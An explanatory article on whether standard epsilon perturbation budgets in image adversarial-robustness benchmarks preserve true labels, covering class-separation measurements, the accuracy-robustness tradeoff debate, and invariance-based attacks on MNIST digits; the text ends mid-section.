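# Whether standard epsilon budgets preserve an image's true label

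## What a perturbation budget assumes about the label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known examples are images. A neural network may correctly classify a photograph of a cat, then misclassify it after an attacker changes its pixel values by amounts a person would barely notice. Over the past decade, researchers have developed many such attacks and trained many models to withstand them. They compare the models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly whatever changes an attacker makes within a fixed limit.

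The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), limits how much an attacker may change an image in a robustness test. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and a model that then answered "dog" would be correct. The test therefore assumes that no change within the budget alters what the image shows. Researchers disagree about how safe this assumption is. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets and concluded that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered handwritten digits within published budgets and found that people read many of the results as different digits.

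### Three distances and a ball

To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of numbers running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Take a grid of only nine pixels and an imaginary dataset with two letters in it, I and L, always in pure white on pure black. Here are the two letters, followed by two altered versions of the I:

```
   I            L          faint L         hazy I

1  0  0      1  0  0      1  0    0      1  0.4  0.4
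1  0  0      1  0  0      1  0    0      1  0.4  0.4
1  0  0      1  1  1      1  0.4  0.4    1  0.4  0.4
```

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three widely used measures of how much an image has been altered. L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, with no limit on how many pixels change. L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. L0 distance is the number of pixels that differ, and a pixel in a colour image counts once even if all three of its colour values change. The distances from the original I to the three other images are as follows.

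| Image | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Faint L | 0.4 | 0.57 | 2 |
| Hazy I | 0.4 | 0.98 | 6 |

Adding a faint stroke to an image of the letter I can turn it into an L, while greying the background leaves it an I. If both edits change each affected pixel by the same amount, L-infinity distance puts the two results equally far from the original. L2 and L0 distance put the hazy I farther away than the L because more of its pixels changed, even though it is still the same letter. Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance of this kind matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, and they leave the search for a better one to others.

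The epsilon-ball around an image is the set of all images within distance ε of it, which is a box when distance is measured in L-infinity. With a budget of 0.1, the ball around the I contains every image whose left column stays between 0.9 and 1 and whose other six pixels stay between 0 and 0.1. At 0.4 the ranges widen to 0.6–1 and 0–0.4, and the ball includes both the hazy I and the faint L.

### The formula and the label inside it

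Tramèr and colleagues write the robust error of a classifier f, in the form most of the field uses, as

**robust error(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ]**

Here x is an image, y is its label in the dataset, and Δ is the attacker's change, whose size ‖Δ‖ may not exceed ε. The term 1{…} equals 1 if the model's prediction on the altered image differs from y, and 0 otherwise. The maximum over the ball counts an image as an error if any allowed change produces a wrong prediction. The expectation E averages these errors over images drawn from the data distribution, and robust accuracy is one minus that average.

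The model sees the perturbed image x + Δ, but its answer is scored against y, the label of the original image x. In the nine-pixel example, with a budget of 0.4, a model that answers "L" when shown the faint L is marked wrong, and a model that answers "I" is marked right. This does no harm so long as every image in the ball still deserves the label y, which Tramèr and colleagues identify as the assumption underneath the definition. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) say that they take their budgets from the literature, where authors choose them so that the true label "should stay the same". That wording expresses an intention, and nothing in the formula checks that the label does stay the same.

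Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted existing definitions of adversarial risk by what each compares with the model's answer on the altered image: the model's answer on the original, the original's true label, or the altered image's true label. Only a mismatch with the altered image's true label guarantees that the model has made a mistake. The usual formula, which uses the original's true label, gives the same results if nearby images always share a true label, a condition Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity".

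If a perturbation within the budget can change the true label, robust error can depend heavily on which label the score uses. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example with strings of bits in place of images. The label is whether a string contains an even number of ones, so flipping any one bit changes it. If the attacker may flip a single bit, a classifier that labels every string correctly has a robust error of 100% under the usual formula, which uses the original string's label. If the score uses the new string's label instead, the same classifier has an error of zero.

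Keeping the old label is practical because, as Gourdeau and colleagues point out, the usual formula needs only the label that the dataset supplies. The alternative needs a true label for every image in the ball, and nobody has labelled those images. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) recommends the usual formula where a wide margin separates the classes and the alternative where much of the data lies near the border between them. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues write in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) that robust accuracy, as usually defined, measures "stability rather than correctness".

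The same y turns up in training. Adversarial training, in the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, solves

**min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + Δ, y) ]**

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the loss is a smooth penalty for wrong answers. For each training image, an attack starts at a random point in the ball and takes small steps in whichever direction raises the loss, moving back to the edge whenever a step would leave the ball. (For handwritten digits Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01.) The training procedure then adjusts θ so that the model gives the answer y on the worst image the attack has found. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, still start from this objective. If the ball happens to contain a faint L, the procedure may pick it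 out and teach the model to call it an I.

Nobody can try every image in a ball, so published robust accuracies are estimates. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because each success proves that the model fails on that image, but a better attack might succeed where these failed. Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a set of four attacks run in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images for which there is a mathematical proof that the model answers y everywhere in the ball. Tramèr and colleagues discuss a handwritten-digit model with such a proof for 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4. The proof rules out a better attack succeeding on those images, but it doesn't show that y is the right label for every image in the ball.

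### The budgets in use

The evidence on whether perturbed images keep their true labels covers a few L-infinity budgets on five datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 contains very small colour photographs in ten classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes, and Restricted ImageNet uses only some of those classes. The last column gives twice each budget, which is used below.

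| Dataset | Budget ε | On a 0–255 scale | Used by | 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | Yang and colleagues | 0.2 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues | 0.6 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 102 | Tramèr and colleagues | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 | Croce and colleagues | 0.063 |
| SVHN | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 8 | Yang and colleagues | 0.063 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 4 | Croce and colleagues | 0.031 |
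| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 1.3 | Yang and colleagues | 0.01 |

The largest of these budgets is eighty times the smallest, so a finding about digits at 0.4 is by itself weak evidence about photographs at 4/255. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which leaves no information for a classifier to use. The largest MNIST budget is not far below that limit.

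The standard budgets for photographs are still 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which the RobustBench leaderboards use. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from those leaderboards. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack.

Researchers often call changes of this size imperceptible, but that is a stronger claim than the formula needs, and it is probably false at 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a trial in which people correctly picked out images altered by that amount more than 80% of the time. Visible speckle on a picture of a cat does not change its true label, though. The premise would fail if the change made people see a different class.

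### Overlapping balls and changed labels

No dataset contains a label for an image that an attacker has altered, so any claim about its true label has to refer to what people would say. Tramèr and colleagues formalise this as a human labelling oracle, O, which assigns to every possible image the label people would give it, or ⊥ ("not a valid example") if they would see no class in it. In practice, researchers approximate O by asking several people to label the image and checking whether they agree.

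The oracle can label far more images than any dataset could contain. The support of a data distribution is the set of images that the distribution can produce. Tramèr and colleagues treat it as strictly smaller than the set of images people can label, partly because dataset makers clean and standardise the images they collect. In the nine-pixel example, the support contains only the crisp I and the crisp L, so the faint L lies outside it even though it is perfectly legible.

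With the oracle in hand one can say how large a change each image tolerates. The class-change distance of an image x with label y is

**ε\*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }**

or, in words, the size of the smallest change after which people see another valid class. Smudging a digit until nobody can read it does not count. Suppose that people see a stroke wherever pixels are at least 0.35 brighter than the background. The class-change distance of the I is then 0.35 in L-infinity distance, because raising the two remaining pixels of the bottom row by that much produces a legible L. A budget of 0.3 is safe for this image and a budget of 0.4 is not. Real images will differ in their class-change distances, while a benchmark applies one budget to them all.

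"The budget is small enough" can mean two different things. The first is that the balls around real images of different classes do not overlap. If an image z lies in two such balls, it is within ε of both centres, so the centres are at most 2ε apart. The formula would then require two different labels for z, and no classifier could reach a robust accuracy of 100%. One can rule out overlap using only the images in the support and their labels, without looking at any altered images.

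The other question, relabelling, is whether the ball around a single image contains any image that people would put in a different class, which is equivalent to ε\*(x) being at most ε. Distances between dataset images are not enough to determine this, because it depends on how people classify images that may lie outside the support.

Suppose we start at the I and brighten the two remaining pixels of the bottom row together from 0 to 1, which turns the image into the L. Only the first and last images belong to the dataset, and they are a distance of 1 apart. With a budget of 0.4, the ball around the I covers the stretch from 0 to 0.4 and the ball around the L covers the stretch from 0.6 to 1, so the balls do not overlap. But people start seeing an L at 0.35. From there to 0.4, the image is still inside the I's ball, so the formula still treats "I" as the correct answer even though people see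 an L.

So even if the epsilon balls around images of different classes never overlap, a perturbation within the budget could still change an image's true label. Overlap does not quite guarantee such a change either. If two balls of different classes share an image that people can read, that image must have the wrong label for at least one of the balls, but the shared image might be a grey blank that people would assign to no class. Yang and colleagues measured overlap, while Tramèr and colleagues tested relabelling by showing people altered digits, so both sets of results could be correct for the same dataset at the same budget.

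## The case that classes lie more than two budgets apart

Adversarial training makes a model more robust but usually less accurate on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that this loss comes from the classification task itself, so better training methods would not remove it. In response, Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in standard image datasets. They argued that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier should exist for these datasets, because images of different classes are more than two budgets apart.

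### The claim that accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary model classified 92.20% of unaltered test images correctly, while adversarially trained models classified 86.54% correctly at a budget of 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. A shortage of training images doesn't seem to be the reason, because on MNIST adversarial training raised accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it only as the training set grew.

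"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" explains this with an invented task in which the conflict is provable. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 numerical features. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, for a small η. Any one of these d features barely helps predict the label, but their average predicts it very well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

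An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. Their mean becomes −0.03y, exactly as in the opposite class, and a classifier that trusts the average now gets about 99.9% of examples wrong. The first feature is safe, because reversing its sign would take a change of more than 1, but it is right only 95% of the time. If p is the probability that the first feature is right, then for any classifier

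**standard accuracy ≥ 1 − δ implies robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)**

In the proof, let α be the probability that the classifier goes against the weak features when the first feature agrees with them, and β the probability that it does so when the first feature points the other way. On unaltered examples, going against the weak features is a mistake, so the error rate is pα + (1 − p)β. Under attack, the weak features point to the wrong label, so the classifier is right only when it goes against them, which happens with probability pβ + (1 − p)α. A low error rate on unaltered examples forces α and β to be small, which keeps robust accuracy small.

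With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier that gets 99% of unaltered examples right therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that gets 96% right has at most 76%. The bound holds even for a classifier built with complete knowledge of the distribution, so more data would not raise it.

In 2019 Tsipras and colleagues called the loss of accuracy in real models an "inevitable consequence" of accuracy and robustness being different goals. In a revised version of the paper, they say only that it "may" be one. They also considered the counterexample that people seem to be both accurate and robust, but answered in 2019 that nobody had concrete evidence of this for the standard datasets. They suggested that models, which outperform people on some of these tasks, might do so by using fragile features that people ignore.

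Yang and colleagues object that the invented task differs from real image data. Its classes are not separated, since the first feature sometimes has the wrong sign and a normal distribution has no upper or lower limit. If the classes in real datasets are separated, the proof does not apply to those datasets.

### Measuring the distance

A distribution is r-separated if any two images of different classes in its support are at least 2r apart:

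**dist(x, x′) ≥ 2r whenever x and x′ belong to different classes**

Yang and colleagues measured datasets because nobody can list every photograph that a distribution could produce. For each training image, they searched the whole training set for the closest image with a different label, in L-infinity distance. The smallest of these distances is the minimum train-train separation. They computed the test-train separation the same way, but started from each test image. The balls stay apart only if the budget is less than half the separation, so the table also gives half of each separation.

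| Dataset | Budget in the paper | Minimum train-train separation | Half | Minimum test-train separation | Half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.3685 | 0.812 | 0.406 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.220 | 0.110 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.110 | 0.055 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.224 | 0.112 |

In all four datasets, the classes lie more than two budgets apart at the budgets used in the paper. The separation divided by twice the budget is only 1.5 for SVHN, 3.4 for CIFAR-10, 3.7 for MNIST and 18 for Restricted ImageNet. Yang and colleagues describe the separations as three to seven times the usual budgets, but the relevant comparison is with twice the budget.

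The result for MNIST depends on the choice of 0.1, which is a small budget for that dataset. Mądry and colleagues used 0.3, as did Tsipras and colleagues, whose claim the paper was written to answer. At 0.3 the balls still don't overlap, because twice the budget is 0.6 and the closest training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart. At 0.4, the largest MNIST budget that Tramèr and colleagues discuss, twice the budget is 0.8, so at least two training digits with different labels have overlapping balls, and no classifier can reach a robust accuracy of 100% on the training set. The balls around test digits still don't overlap those around training digits of another class, but the margin is narrow, since the closest such pair is 0.812 apart. The overlap at 0.4 may well involve very few digits, because a training digit is on average 0.990 away from the nearest one with a different label.

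Large separations are also fairly easy to get with L-infinity distance. It depends only on the pixel value that differs most, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values that could differ widely, as Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) point out in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. Two digit images could match almost everywhere and still be 0.737 apart because a single pixel is bright in one and dark in the other.

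Restricted ImageNet is also limited by its broad classes. Tsipras and colleagues made its nine classes by merging similar ImageNet classes, and "dog" alone covers 118 of the original thousand. The gap between dogs and cats is therefore no evidence about the gap between two breeds of terrier, which a model for the full ImageNet has to tell apart.

The separations for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet hold only because Yang and colleagues left out a few images. One SVHN training image appears twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5. Two others were very close together, and one of them is plainly mislabelled. Removing three of the 73,257 training images raised the minimum separation to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they left out three pictures that each appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. Identical pictures are a distance of 0 apart, so with the duplicates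 included, both datasets would fail at any budget. Leaving them out seems reasonable, since no classifier can give the same picture two answers. But the claim then applies only to the cleaned datasets, and one labelling error among tens of thousands of images can reduce the minimum separation to zero.

Other researchers have repeated parts of the measurement. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, obtained the same minimums for MNIST and, to within 0.001, for CIFAR-10. Their figures for Restricted ImageNet are higher, at 0.235 and 0.271, but the original figures are also far above twice the budget. Siedel and colleagues measured the training and test sets of CIFAR-10 together and found a minimum of 0.2118, or 54/255. Their measurement includes distances between test images, which Yang and colleagues did not report.

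### From separation to a robust classifier

If a distribution is r-separated, it is possible to write down a classifier that no attack with a budget below r can fool. Yang and colleagues give every image x a score for each class i,

**fᵢ(x) = dist(x, class i) / r**

where dist(x, class i) is the distance from x to the closest image of class i in the support. The classifier answers with the class that has the lowest score, which is simply the nearest class.

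An unaltered image x of class y is at distance 0 from that class, so its score for y is 0. Every image of any other class is at least 2r away, so its score for every other class is at least 2r/r = 2. The correct class therefore has the lowest score, by a margin of at least 2.

If an attacker changes x by a distance of at most ε, the triangle inequality implies that its distance to any class changes by at most ε, so each score changes by at most ε/r. (A function is called Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Here the multiple is 1/r.) The score for y rises from 0 to at most ε/r, and every other score stays at or above 2 − ε/r. When ε is smaller than r, the score for y is below 1 and all the others are above 1, so the classifier still outputs y. This holds for every image in the support, so the classifier's accuracy and robust accuracy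 are both 100%.

The budget has to be strictly smaller than r because the scores of two classes can tie at 1 when it equals r. The scores below use the train-train separations from the datasets.

| Dataset | Budget ε | r | Score of the right class, at most | Score of any other class, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.3685 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3685 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.3685 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
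| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.106 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.047 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.06 | 1.94 |

Only at 0.4 on MNIST can a wrong class have the lowest score.

In this proof, an answer is right if it matches the label of the original image. In the nine-pixel example, the I and the L are 1 apart, so r is 0.5. The faint L, whose bottom stroke has a brightness of 0.4, is 0.4 from the I and 0.6 from the L. Dividing these distances by r gives scores of 0.8 for I and 1.2 for L, so the nearest-class rule gives the label "I" even though people read an L.

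The rule also requires knowing the full support. When only a training set is available, the closest approximation is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the nearest training image. Yang and colleagues note that the two differ on any finite sample, and the theorem does not guarantee that nearest-neighbour classification will work on new images.

### Networks that had seen the test set

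A perfect classifier might exist and still be too complicated for a neural network to represent. To check this, Yang and colleagues gave standard networks access to the test images during training, which they call an "unfair advantage", and then tested them on the same images. They trained the networks with robust self-training, a variant of adversarial training that adds the loss on the unaltered image to a weighted loss on the worst altered one.

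| Dataset (budget) | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1) | 99.98% | 99.99% |
| SVHN (0.031) | 99.90% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.031) | 99.99% | 100% |

These figures make it very unlikely that the networks are too limited to classify the images robustly, because some setting of their parameters gives the dataset's label on nearly every test image and on nearly every altered version the attack could find. The figures are also consistent with the measured separations, since overlapping balls around images from different classes would have forced errors.

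These robust accuracies are upper bounds, like all those that come from attacks. They do not show that anyone could find such a setting from the training images alone, because the networks had been trained on the test labels. There is no such network for Restricted ImageNet or for MNIST at 0.3. The experiment also cannot detect a changed class, because it scores every answer against the original label.

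### Why ordinary training falls short

When Yang and colleagues trained networks in the usual way, without the test images, the conflict between accuracy and robustness returned on three of the four datasets. They compared several robust training methods, including TRADES, which penalises a network when its output on an altered image differs from its output on the original. The table below compares ordinary training with TRADES at the strongest penalty they tried. The MNIST results are for the larger of their two MNIST networks.

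| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, TRADES | Robust accuracy on training images, TRADES | Robust accuracy on test images, TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (0.1) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| SVHN (0.031) | 95.9% | 91.8% | 82.0% | 58.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (0.031) | 93.8% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| Restricted ImageNet (0.005) | 93.5% | 88.9% | 87.4% | 82.1% |

TRADES does not reduce accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it reduces accuracy by more than nine percentage points, and the network is robust on 91% of its training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to poor generalisation, meaning that the network's behaviour on training images does not carry over well to new ones.

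They tried to improve generalisation with dropout, a standard technique that switches off a random share of a network's units during training. It helped most on SVHN, where the TRADES network's robust accuracy rose from 58.1% to 63.2% and the gap between training and test images shrank from 23.9 points to 6.0. On CIFAR-10 the same gap shrank from 42.7 points to 26.5, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell by 12.4 points. On test images it rose by only 3.7 points, to 52.3%.

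A small generalisation gap does not guarantee a robust model. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) lists an existing method, AWP, with a robust generalisation gap of only 6.90 points on CIFAR-10 but a robust accuracy of 51.90%. The best CIFAR-10 models have since reached much higher robust accuracy, but Bunzel still finds that robust models are substantially less accurate than ordinary ones of the same architecture.

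So nobody has yet trained the kind of network the theorem describes without showing it the test images. This doesn't refute the theorem, which doesn't cover how to find the classifier. Siedel and colleagues offer modest support for the view that the conflict is avoidable. They added small amounts of random noise to CIFAR-10 training images and found that accuracy on unaltered images improved slightly. However, random noise is much easier to withstand than a deliberate attack.

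The theorem relies on scores that change slowly near the data, so Yang and colleagues also estimated how sharply each network's outputs can change within the budget. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was 426 for the ordinary network and 13 for the TRADES network in the table. Smoother networks were generally more robust, but smoothness alone did not determine robustness. A network trained with gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss, was almost as smooth as a TRADES network with a weaker penalty (28.5 against 28.0) but had about half its robust accuracy (21.3% against 43.7%).

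### What the reviewers disputed

Three reviewers raised objections to the paper, which Yang and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. One wrote that no real-world data have well-separated classes, because lighting and lenses vary and objects block one another from view. Yang and colleagues replied that r-separation does not require the images of a class to resemble each other. Dimmer lighting makes pictures of turtles more varied, but it doesn't bring any of them close to a picture of a fish. To illustrate this, they moved a picture of a turtle from Restricted ImageNet towards a picture of a fish by twice the budget of 0.005, and it still looked much more like a turtle. Nobody in the exchange otherwise considered what an altered image shows, and this change was a thirtieth of the usual MNIST budget.

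The same reviewer complained that the nearest-class rule would need all the training data to classify each image. The authors agreed that this was impractical and said they had meant the rule only as an existence proof. The reviewer raised the paper's score.

A second reviewer thought the attack too weak because it took only ten steps. The authors pointed to an appendix with a stronger attack, which targets each wrong class in turn for 20 steps. It lowered most robust accuracies by one to five points and left the overall pattern unchanged. The reviewer accepted this but still found the discussion of generalisation thin. The authors conceded that developing a theory of how neural networks generalise under attack was a long-standing open problem.

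The third reviewer noticed that smoother models were not always more robust. On the smaller of the two MNIST networks, the smoothest model had a robust accuracy of 93.68%, while a rougher one trained with plain adversarial training had 97.21%. The reviewer also doubted that the conclusion was new, since others had already shown that training on altered images can improve accuracy. The authors replied that they claim near-perfect accuracy and robustness are possible together, which is very different from a small improvement. The reviewer was not persuaded and kept the same score.

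### Data are not supports

Yang and colleagues themselves make the most important qualification. Their theorem concerns the support of a distribution, but they measured only datasets, so the results "do not imply perfect distributional accuracy and robustness". They argue that nearby images from different classes must at least be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. They also cite lower bounds on error, based on optimal transport, that are zero for typical budgets. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) covers this line of work. Concluding that a perfect classifier exists for all images still requires assuming that the datasets represent the full support.

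Park and colleagues reject the conclusion more directly. They gave each test image the label of the closest training image in L-infinity distance, which was correct for 78.92% of MNIST digits but only 18.23% of CIFAR-10 images, where guessing would score 10%. The classes are separated, but the images within each class are so spread out that a new image often lies closer to a training image of the wrong class. They infer that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is intrinsic to the images, which goes too far, because the failure of one simple rule does not show that every classifier must fail. Ordinary networks already classify more than 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The experiment does show that the training images cover the support too sparsely to replace it in the nearest-class rule.

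Another problem with using separated datasets to answer Tsipras and colleagues is that a dataset drawn from their invented task would be separated too. Suppose someone drew 60,000 examples with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Any two examples with opposite labels would differ in 10,000 noisy features, and the largest of those differences would almost certainly exceed 4 for every pair. That is more than 30 times 0.12, which is twice the attacker's budget, so the nearest-class rule would be perfectly robust on those 60,000 examples. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust on new examples from the same task. Noise alone can keep the members of a sample far apart, and in a control by Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 images with randomly assigned labels were also more than two budgets apart.

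## The case that MNIST budgets let the digit change

Yang and colleagues compared dataset images only with one another, but Tramèr and colleagues changed handwritten digits within published MNIST budgets and showed the results to people. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within a budget of 0.4, people read 88% of them as a different digit. At 0.3, the budget that Mądry and colleagues used, people read 26% of the hand-edited digits as a different digit.

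### What the budget allows a pixel to do

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, plotted MNIST's pixel values and found that they cluster around 0 (black) and 1 (white). An L-infinity budget of ε lets an attacker raise every black pixel to ε and lower every white one to 1 − ε at the same time.

To change a digit, an attacker usually has to draw a stroke, hide a stroke, or both. A new stroke on a black background can reach a brightness of at most ε. To hide an old stroke, the attacker can dim it to 1 − ε and brighten the background around it to ε, which leaves a contrast of 1 − 2ε.

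| Budget ε | Black can rise to | White can fall to | Greatest contrast of a new stroke | Least contrast of an old stroke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The values in the last two columns are equal at a budget of one third. At 0.3, an original stroke that the attacker tries to hide still has more contrast than any stroke the attacker can add. At 0.4, an added stroke can have twice the contrast of the original one. At 0.5, the attacker can erase the original stroke, leaving the uniform grey that Mądry and colleagues describe.

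Contrast is only a rough guide to what people read. Some changes don't require hiding any of the original strokes, since closing the gaps on the left side of a 3 makes it an 8, and people may be able to read a faint stroke if nothing distracts from it. So the table doesn't rule out changed digits at 0.3, though it suggests they should be much easier to make at 0.4.

Jacobsen and colleagues use a simple classifier to show why high robustness at such budgets can be a bad sign. The classifier rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 and passes the result to a neural network. Rounding removes nearly all perturbations smaller than 0.5, so the classifier is extremely robust on MNIST. But if the strokes that distinguish an image people read as a 1 from one they read as a 4 are slightly darker than 0.5, rounding can also make the two images identical, and the network then has to give both the same answer.

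### Two opposite kinds of error

The idea of attacking what a model ignores comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), by Jacobsen, Behrmann, Zemel and Bethge. They argued that deep networks are too sensitive to task-irrelevant changes and too invariant to changes that matter. Their attacks could alter an image by any amount. In 2019, Jacobsen and Behrmann joined Carlini, Tramèr and Papernot to look for changes within the usual budgets that matter but that models ignore, and presented the results at a workshop. The 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, written by the same five researchers, adds a larger budget and digits edited by hand.

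Take a model f that correctly gives an image x the label y, and let O be the human oracle. An altered image x\* within the budget, so that ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε, can expose either of two errors:

**sensitivity-based: f(x\*) ≠ y, but O(x\*) = y**

**invariance-based: f(x\*) = y, but O(x\*) is neither y nor ⊥**

A sensitivity-based adversarial example, which Jacobsen and colleagues call "perturbation-based", changes the model's answer but not the digit people see. In an invariance-based one, people see a new digit but the model keeps its old answer. The standard formula for robust error counts that old answer as correct.

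A model that always predicts "3" is the extreme case. No perturbation can change its prediction, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples. But every legible image of another digit within the budget of a 3 is an invariance-based adversarial example, because the model still predicts "3" after the digit has changed.

Jacobsen and colleagues also give an example of a nearly perfect model making both errors on data whose true labels don't depend on anyone's judgement. Each data point lies on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, which share a centre and have radii of 1 and 1.3, and its label is the sphere it lies on. Their model classifies a point by its distance from the centre but leaves out 10 of the 500 coordinates. It still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points right, because those 10 coordinates usually contribute only about 2% of the squared distance.

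An attacker can exploit the ten coordinates that the model ignores. For a typical point on the inner sphere, the 490 coordinates that the model uses have a squared length of about 0.98. A point on the outer sphere needs a squared length of 1.69, so the attacker stretches the other ten until their squared length is 0.71. Their length grows from about 0.14 to 0.84, an L2 change of roughly 0.70. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the model still classifies it as "inner" because the 490 coordinates have not changed. The opposite attack works on points that start on the outer sphere. The attacker shrinks the 490 coordinates and stretches the other ten to compensate, which keeps the point on its sphere but changes the model's output. Testing only for sensitivity would reveal no fault in this model on the inner sphere.

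A budget preserves the label if people still see the same digit, whatever a model predicts. The attacks on MNIST were therefore designed to change what people see, without using a model's predictions. The researchers tested classifiers only afterwards, and robust ones mostly still predicted the original digit for images whose digit had changed at a budget of 0.3.

### How the attacks build a new digit

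Both automated attacks use real digits of another class. Jacobsen and colleagues first enlarge the training set by rotating its digits by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to 6 pixels, shearing them by up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%. They assume that these transformations preserve a digit's label, and they had people check this and dropped the candidates that broke the assumption. The larger set makes it more likely that some digit of another class lines up closely with the image under attack.

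The L0 attack may change a pixel by any amount but tries to change few pixels. Suppose the starting image is an 8. The attack searches the transformed digits of every other class for the one that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, and finds a 3. It then marks each pixel where the two images differ by more than 0.5, a threshold that Jacobsen and colleagues call arbitrary.

Many of the marked pixels have nothing to do with the difference between an 8 and a 3. A stroke may just be a little longer or thicker in one image than in the other. The attack therefore uses spectral clustering to group the marked pixels into connected regions, then tries every combination of regions, so three regions give eight combinations. In Jacobsen and colleagues' example, one combination leaves the image an 8, another produces a 3 with unnecessary extra pixels along the bottom, and a third produces a 3 with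 the smallest change that works.

The attack uses a generative model, trained to produce digits of a given class, to choose among the combinations without asking a person each time. The model scores how plausible each candidate is as an example of the new digit. This selection halves the number of changed pixels on average. Over 1,000 images, the attack changed a mean of 25.9 pixels, about 3% of the 784 in an MNIST image, and took several minutes per image.

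The L-infinity attack is simpler, because the budget applies to each pixel separately. It uses target classes that Jacobsen and colleagues found convincing by trial and error. A 1, for example, always becomes a 7 or a 4. The attack finds a close transformed digit t of the target class and moves every pixel towards it:

**x\*ᵢ = xᵢ + clip(tᵢ − xᵢ, −ε, ε)**

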